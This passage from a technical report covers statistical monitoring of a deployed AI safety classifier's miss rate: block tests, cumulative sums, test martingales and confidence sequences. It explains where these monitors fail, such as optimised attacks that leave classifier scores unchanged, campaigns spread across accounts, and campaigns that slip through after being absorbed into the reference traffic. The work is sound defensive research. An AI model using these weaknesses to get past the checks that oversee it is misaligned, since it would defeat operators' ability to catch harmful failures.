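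Another approach is to remove the correlation before counting by taking only one case from each campaign or account, so that near-copies can't fill a block. In the earlier example, a block of 20 campaigns with ten identical copies each had a 26% chance of a false alarm. With one case from each of 200 campaigns, the chance falls to the usual 0.6%, but at ten attacks per campaign the block takes 2,000 attacks to fill.

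The rule for choosing one case from each campaign affects the measured miss rate. If a campaign counts as missed whenever any of its attacks gets through, ten independent attempts, each with a 5% miss rate, give a 40% chance of a miss. Choosing one attack at random or taking the first avoids this inflation, but the first attempt doesn't reflect anything the attacker learns afterwards.

Either way, the operator is now measuring a miss rate that counts each campaign once, rather than the rate across all attacks. The classifier in the earlier example misses 2% of ordinary attacks and 32% of attacks in campaigns, with an average of 5%. Out of 500 attacks, 450 are separate and 50 belong to one campaign. Counting the campaign once leaves 451 cases with an expected miss rate of 2.1%. A test against 5% would have very little power, so the developer would need to certify a new nominal rate that also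 counts each campaign once.

Campaigns are also hard to recognise, because the text of near-copies can differ, as it did in Elzer and colleagues' honeypots, and an attacker can spread a campaign over many accounts. Leong recommends sampling from independent sessions when monitoring a classifier's scores, but cautions that this may reduce the dependence between samples without removing it.

### Calibrating on streams without attacks

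The monitor in Leong's main study keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier and compares them with a fixed reference set from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Successive windows overlap almost completely, so the usual tables for this statistic don't apply. Leong instead ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest value in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. This method accounts for the overlap, the window length and the stream length without a formula.

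The experiment covered four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window lengths and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 altered ones, most of them harmful. A run counted as a detection if the monitor raised its alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. By this measure, the monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs, with an average delay of 39.7 prompts for windows of 100. It eventually raised an alarm in every altered stream, so all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or in the matching stream.

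These figures are for an abrupt switch from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, which is much easier to detect than a rise in the miss rate. When Leong used 22 attacks optimised to fool one of the classifiers, the monitor for that classifier failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The classifier gave most of these attacks the same low scores as harmless prompts, so its scores barely changed.

Fifty streams are few for estimating a 97th-percentile threshold, which depends on the two or three highest maxima. If the threshold were the second-highest of 50 independent maxima, its true false-alarm probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The measured false-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another, and much of that spread may be noise in the thresholds. The streams also shared prompts, because all of them came from one pool of 1,000.

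More varied harmless traffic caused a larger problem. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, to imitate production traffic. With the original threshold, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, the 5.4-fold increase mentioned earlier. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The increase might be larger in real use, because Leong first removed every prompt that the classifier scored as probably unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing.

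A block test can't use harmless streams in this way, since a stream without attacks contains no cases. The nearest equivalent is to run the release version of the classifier on a recorded sequence of attacks, in the original order, and count the misses in each block. This preserves the bursts and also helps explain an alarm. If the release version misses the same attacks as the current one, the attacks have changed and the update didn't cause the alarm.

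### Learning from a period that contained failures

All these corrections rely on the classifier having worked normally during the calibration period. If it was failing during part of that period, the operator will mistake those failures for ordinary variation. Suppose the counts that gave a variance factor of 10.5 came from a year in which several new jailbreaks went unnoticed for weeks, and the operator raises the threshold to 46. If the miss rate later settles at 20%, four times the promised average, a block of 200 independent cases has only about a one-in-six chance of raising an alarm. The original threshold of 19 would almost certainly have raised one in the first block.

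*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 hospitals on the outcomes of heart patients. Several hospitals stood out without a correction, but after the researchers allowed for a variance factor of 4.39, only one had a result bad enough for an alert. The others may have been false alarms, caused by differences between patients that the model didn't include. But poor care at several hospitals would also have increased the variance factor, and the correction would have hidden that too.

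A robust estimate reduces the danger. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, uses a Winsorised variance factor, which pulls the most extreme results in to a set value before the calculation, so that a few very bad units can't widen the limits for all the others. This works when failures are rare, but if half the calibration period was bad, the bad blocks are no longer extreme.

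The operator can more safely estimate the correlation from evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier having worked in deployment, such as pre-release test attacks grouped by campaign. It can also set a maximum variance factor in advance, so that a bad year can't raise the threshold without limit, and exclude blocks only for reasons it wrote down before seeing the counts. Otherwise it could keep excluding blocks until it got the threshold it wanted.

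An operator who has promised only an average could also keep both thresholds. In the Beta(1, 19) example, a block of 200 reaches 19 misses about once every 12 weeks, rarely enough that someone can read the missed attacks each time. If most come from one campaign, the operator can fix the weakness it exploited without claiming that the average has risen. A count of 46 would be much stronger evidence that the average has risen, but waiting for it would leave most campaigns uninvestigated.

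## Tests that update after every case

Every block test needs a block size, and no single size suits every rise in the miss rate. Two other kinds of test avoid this choice by updating a running total after each case. A cumulative-sum test keeps a score that goes up with each miss and down with each catch. A test martingale, which Valentin used to monitor the robot, measures the same evidence as the capital of a gambler who bets on misses.

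### The cumulative sum

Cumulative-sum tests, often called CUSUM charts, date from 1954. The operator chooses a higher miss rate, p1, that it wants to detect quickly. Each case then gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely its outcome is at p1 than at p0. For a nominal rate of 5% and a doubling to 10%, the scores are

miss: ln(0.10 / 0.05) = +0.693

catch: ln(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054

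The operator adds each score to the running total S but never lets the total fall below zero:

S after this case = max(0, S before it + score)

The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. A short sequence looks like this:

| Case | Outcome | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | caught | −0.054 | 0 |
| 2 | missed | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | caught | −0.054 | 0.639 |
| 4 | caught | −0.054 | 0.585 |
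| 5 | missed | +0.693 | 1.278 |
| 6 | caught | −0.054 | 1.224 |

Without the floor at zero, a year of normal operation would leave a large negative total, and a new failure would have to cancel it before causing an alarm. The floor also helps date the start of a problem, which can be estimated as the last time the total was zero.

About 13 catches cancel one miss, so the total tends to climb only if the miss rate is above about 7%. A lasting rise to 6% would put the miss rate above the promised limit but would rarely cause an alarm.

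Whole numbers make the calculations easier, with 13 points for a miss and −1 for a catch. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, explain that a chart based on the number of cases between misses raises alarms at exactly the same points as the case-by-case chart, if the two have matching parameters and starting values. Some earlier researchers had found the between-misses chart more sensitive because they started both at zero. This gave the between-misses chart an advantage, since its zero corresponds to a score slightly above zero on the case-by-case chart.

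Operators can deliberately give the score a head start. Saccucci and colleagues recommend starting it at half the threshold, and the chemical company DuPont did this for most of its more than 100,000 daily CUSUMs. Suppose a miss adds 13 points, the threshold is 133, and the miss rate has already doubled when monitoring begins. A head start of 66 points then reduces the average detection delay from about 300 cases to 177, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 77,000 cases to 75,000. This would be useful just after retraining a classifier, when a new fault is most likely.

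### Delays at equal false-alarm rates

The table compares two cumulative sums with the block tests whose thresholds gave similar false-alarm rates. One cumulative sum is designed to detect a miss rate of 10%. The other is designed to detect 30% and uses whole-number scores of 6 for a miss and −1 for a catch. Delays are the average number of cases from the rise in the miss rate to the alarm, when the rise begins at an arbitrary point after a long normal period.

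| Test | Cases between false alarms | Rise to 10% | Rise to 20% | Rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 50, threshold 9 | 66,000 | 870 | 80 | 50 |
| Blocks of 100, threshold 13 | 68,000 | 530 | 100 | 80 |
| Blocks of 200, threshold 20 | 75,000 | 410 | 170 | 140 |
| Cumulative sum aimed at 10%, threshold 133 | 77,000 | 280 | 67 | 38 |
| Cumulative sum aimed at 30%, threshold 30 | 66,000 | 920 | 59 | 26 |

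The cumulative sum aimed at 10% detects rises of every size faster than all three block tests, although it has the fewest false alarms. Its advantage is smallest for steep rises. If the operator raises block alarms as soon as the count reaches the threshold, blocks of 50 detect a jump to 30% about as quickly.

The operator still has to choose p1, and a poor choice can delay detection. The cumulative sum aimed at 30% takes 920 cases to detect a doubling, longer than any of the block tests. A mathematical result from 1986 shows that the cumulative sum is the best possible test for the rise it is aimed at, but Bourke (2021) points out in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* that this result concerns the worst-case delay. When tests are judged by their average delay after a long normal period, slightly different scores can do better, by up to 10% in Bourke's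 calculations.

Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023) note in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* that, for short-lived changes, experts usually recommend charts that judge each sample separately, as a block test does. That advice holds for the cumulative sum aimed at 10%, which raises an alarm only about 30% of the time when 25 consecutive cases have a miss rate of 30%, compared with 53% for a block of 50 that contains the whole rise. But the cumulative sum aimed at 30% has at least a 55% chance of raising an alarm wherever the rise begins, whereas blocks of 50 have only a 17% chance if a boundary splits the rise in half. So the size of rise a test is aimed at matters more here than the type of test. Zwetsloot and colleagues support running both types together, which would also protect an operator that doesn't know what kind of rise to expect.

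The false-alarm figures hold under the every-moment null, even if the cases are dependent. Changing a catch to a miss can never lower a later total, so the coupling proof for block tests applies here too. Under the average null, bursts can still cause false alarms, as they do with block tests. Eleven consecutive misses of one repeated prompt raise the score aimed at 10% from zero to 143, which is enough for an alarm.

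### What grouping costs

When the miss rate doubles, blocks of 200 take about 130 cases longer to detect the change than the cumulative sum aimed at 10%. Waiting for the block to end accounts for only about 30 of those cases. Most of the rest come from restarting the count for each block.

Schuh, Woodall and Camelio (2013), in *The Effect of Aggregating Data When Monitoring a Poisson Process*, studied how grouping affects a test that carries evidence over from one period to the next. They compared two cumulative sum tests for events that occur at random times, such as workplace accidents. One updated after every event, using the time since the last one, and the other updated at the end of each period, using the number of events in it. They varied the length of the period and found that grouping can significantly worsen detection. They warn that in safety applications the delay could lead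 to unnecessary injuries and deaths. In her dissertation, *Occupational Safety Surveillance Using a Statistical Monitoring Approach*, Schuh also compared the tests on accident data from an industrial partner and again favoured less grouping.

These studies monitor events per unit of time, so the size of the effect may differ for the share of cases that a classifier misses. Zwetsloot and colleagues say grouping can also remove noise and reduce the correlation between successive observations, but they advise against grouping too much because that loses information.

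### Betting against the promised rate

The cumulative sum limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. A test martingale can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The test can be described as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each case, bets one nineteenth of the current capital on a miss. The bet pays 19 to 1, which is fair if the miss rate is 5%. A miss therefore doubles the capital, and a catch multiplies it by 18/19, or 0.947. These factors are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms gave the scores of +0.693 and −0.054. For the six cases in the earlier table, the capital goes from 1 to 0.95, 1.89, 1.80, 1.70, 3.40 and 3.22. The test raises an alarm if the capital reaches 100.

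A gambler is unlikely to become rich at fair odds, so a large capital is evidence that the miss rate is above 5%. Ville's inequality makes this exact. Suppose the every-moment null holds, so each case has a probability m of at most 5% of being missed, given everything before it. The proof has four steps:

1. The expected factor for the next case is 2m + (18/19)(1 − m) = 18/19 + (20/19)m. This is exactly 1 when m is 5%, and less when m is lower.
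2. Let the gambler stop on reaching 100, or after N cases if that never happens. No bet has a positive expected gain, so the expected final capital is at most the starting capital of 1.
3. The final capital is at least 100 if there was an alarm, and it is never negative. Its expected value is therefore at least 100 times the probability of an alarm, so that probability is at most 1/100.
4. This holds for every N, however large, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is also at most 1%.

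By comparison, blocks of 200 with a threshold of 19 have a 25% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 cases. Like the coupling proof, the guarantee doesn't require the cases to be independent, but it fails under the average null. For example, seven consecutive misses of one repeated prompt take the capital from 1 to 128.

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same alarm rule for robots and other controlled systems. They monitor a function that should not increase on average while the system operates safely, and the gambler bets on increases. Steady small violations build up the gambler's capital, whereas isolated ones have little lasting effect.

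If the miss rate is 10% from the first case, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207

per case. Reaching 100 requires growth of ln 100 = 4.605, which takes about 4.605/0.0207 = 223 cases. The true average is about 235, because the last miss usually carries the capital past 100. Either figure is well below the 374 cases that blocks of 200 with a threshold of 20 need from the start of a block.

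### When the rise comes late

The advantage disappears if the classifier works well at first. At a miss rate of 5%, the logarithm of the capital falls on average by 0.0167 per case, so each case at that rate adds about 0.8 cases to the delay in detecting a later increase. After 1,000 such cases, detecting a doubling of the miss rate takes about 1,030 cases instead of 223. After a year at 100 cases a week, it takes about 4,400 cases, or 44 weeks. The capital falls even faster if the miss rate is below the nominal rate, as it usually is for a classifier certified with a margin.

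One solution is to restart the test regularly. Cao and colleagues run a separate test for each episode of a robot's operation, which limits the chance of a false alarm within each episode rather than over the system's lifetime.

The cumulative sum is equivalent to restarting as often as possible, with a new gambler starting at every case with a capital of 1, and tracking whichever gambler is richest. In the six-case example, the gambler who started at case 2 has the most, 3.40. The logarithm of 3.40 is 1.224, which is the running total.

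Because every new gambler brings fresh capital, the 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm no longer holds. If the alarm is set at a capital of 100, a theorem from 1971 guarantees only that false alarms are at least 100 cases apart on average. The actual interval is much longer, roughly 7,000 cases if the true miss rate is 5%. An operator who relied on the theorem to get 75,000 cases between false alarms would have to set the alarm at a capital of 75,000, and detecting a doubling of the miss rate from a score of zero would then take about 500 cases. Using the exact false-alarm rate to set the alarm, as in the table, reduces this to about 300.

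An operator can also keep the lifetime guarantee by dividing a single unit of capital among gamblers who start at different times. Suppose a new gambler starts every 100 cases and the j-th gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)). The shares are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, and each share is held until its gambler starts. The expected total, including capital not yet used, never exceeds 1 under the null, so Ville's inequality still applies.

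If the miss rate doubles after a year, just as the 53rd gambler starts with a share of 1/2,862, that gambler would need to multiply its capital by 286,200 to cause an alarm by itself. This takes about 610 cases, or six weeks instead of 44 weeks. The delay still grows with the length of the quiet period, but only logarithmically.

An operator who is unsure how large the rise will be can use the same method but split the capital, betting half as before and half as if the miss rate had risen to 30%. If the rise is present from the start, the split increases the detection delay for a doubling of the miss rate from 223 cases to about 257, and reduces the delay for a jump to 30% from 27 cases to about 16.

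### Tracking a deployed model's risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a method of this kind for deployed machine-learning models. They wanted to monitor a model continuously and give a warning only when a change in the data made it significantly worse.

An ordinary confidence bound is unsuitable for continuous checking. In one of their simulations, an ordinary lower bound had the intended 10% chance of error when computed once, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point soon exceeded 10%. They therefore use a confidence sequence, a bound that has only a small chance of ever being wrong, however often the operator updates it.

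The method has three steps:

1. Before release, calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate from labelled data.
2. In deployment, calculate a lower confidence sequence for the error rate, updating it as labels arrive, one at a time or in batches.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the pre-release upper bound plus a tolerance, such as five percentage points.

If each bound has a 0.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. An operator who has promised a fixed rate can compare the lower bound with that rate and use the whole 1% error allowance in step 2.

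In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits received altered ones in batches of 50. The alarm was meant to go off only if the error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Some alterations did little harm and caused no alarm. Only moving the digits within the image consistently caused one, although this seems the mildest change to a human eye.

When the data may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test a null hypothesis about the running average of the error rate. This suits an operator who has promised an average error rate, but a late rise moves the running average only slowly. The method also assumes the cases are independent.

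*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) addresses a similar delay when the original rate is unknown. Its method computes one confidence sequence forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. If each sequence has a chance α of error, false alarms are at least 1/(2α) observations apart on average. With α at 1%, this guarantees an average gap of only 50 observations.

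Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, describe a method that also needs no known starting rate. After each new case, they apply Fisher's exact test to every split of the record into an earlier and a later part, and use the strongest result. They designed one version to give a false alarm about every 500 cases, but in simulations with a true rate of 5%, false alarms came a little over 600 cases apart. Both methods can show that a classifier has become worse, but neither tests whether it meets a promised rate.

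### Cumulative sums without confirmed labels

All the tests so far need confirmed cases, but Sandoval and Topcu apply cumulative sums to estimated errors. They use small statistical models to estimate, from the classifier's internal state, the probability that each verdict agrees with the operator's policy. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate models because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing an attack. For each kind of verdict, the monitor counts items whose estimated probability of being correct is below 50% and, separately, below 95%. It raises an alarm if any of the four counts grows faster than it did on 2,000 items without a campaign.

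The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 simulated runs, ten for each campaign. In each run, the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily to 30% over 19,000 items. The median share at the first alarm was 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had passed since the campaign began, and roughly 420 of them came from the campaign. Given the miss rates for the different campaigns, the classifier would have missed between about 45 and 170 of those 420.

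Sandoval and Topcu chose thresholds that allowed up to a 30% chance of a false alarm over the 19,000 items, and they measured a rate of 15.6%. A service that handles a million items a day would process 19,000 in less than half an hour, so its operator would need a much stricter limit and would have to accept slower detection. A simpler monitor, which compared recent classifier scores with a reference set as Leong's does, also detected all 100 campaigns. It raised its first alarm later, at a median campaign share of 13.4%, but it raised no false alarms in the 90 streams without a campaign. The cumulative sum may therefore detect campaigns earlier partly because its false-alarm rate is higher.

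A cumulative sum works well with steady growth because evidence builds up without long gaps in which the sum could fall. Sandoval and Topcu did not test campaigns that send the same number of attacks in short bursts, which might give a different result.

Another experiment shows the danger of treating failures as normal traffic. After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu repaired the estimates using newly labelled items, added the campaign to the reference traffic, and started another campaign. In two of the five series, the last campaign caused no alarm, although campaigns of the same kinds had always caused one when run alone. By then, attacks made up 43% of the reference traffic in one series and 54% in the other. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the undetected campaigns were doing harm.

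### Where blocks are still useful

Block tests are easier to explain and check than cumulative sums. Anyone with a binomial table can confirm that 12 misses in 100 cases is too many for a promised rate of 5%. Finding the threshold for a cumulative sum takes a longer calculation or a simulation. Simplicity also affects whether people use a method. Zwetsloot and colleagues repeat the quality-control pioneer W. Edwards Deming's observation that organisations will not adopt a procedure that needs an expert statistician's regular attention.

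Blocks also fit regular reports. Schuh and Canham-Chervak (2014), in *Statistical Process Control Charts for Public Health Monitoring*, describe charts of quarterly injury rates for the US Army. They chose a chart for grouped data because the army collects and reports injuries by period, though they note that less grouping would reveal changes sooner. Monthly counts would also provide a 24-point baseline in two years, instead of the six years needed with quarterly counts. A classifier's operator could similarly publish one count per block, which an outside auditor could check without knowing the order of the verdicts. The operator can still use the other tests by updating a cumulative sum or a test martingale once a month, with some delay.

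Late labels are also easier to handle with blocks. If reviewers confirm a miss three weeks after the attack, the operator only has to add one to that block's count. A cumulative sum depends on the order of cases because it has a floor at zero, so the operator has to recalculate every total from that case on. Waiting for all the labels avoids the recalculation but reduces the benefit of updating after every case. At 100 cases a week, the 130 cases that a cumulative sum saves over blocks of 200 amount to about nine days, less than half of a three-week labelling delay.

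Labeling mistakes also affect a block test for less time than they affect a cumulative sum. If a reviewer wrongly labels ten harmless items as misses, the errors affect only the one or two blocks that include them. In the cumulative sum aimed at 10%, the same ten errors add 130 points. At a miss rate of 5%, the total falls by only 0.3 points per case on average, so it would take more than 400 cases to return to its usual level. One more real miss soon after the errors could cause a false alarm.
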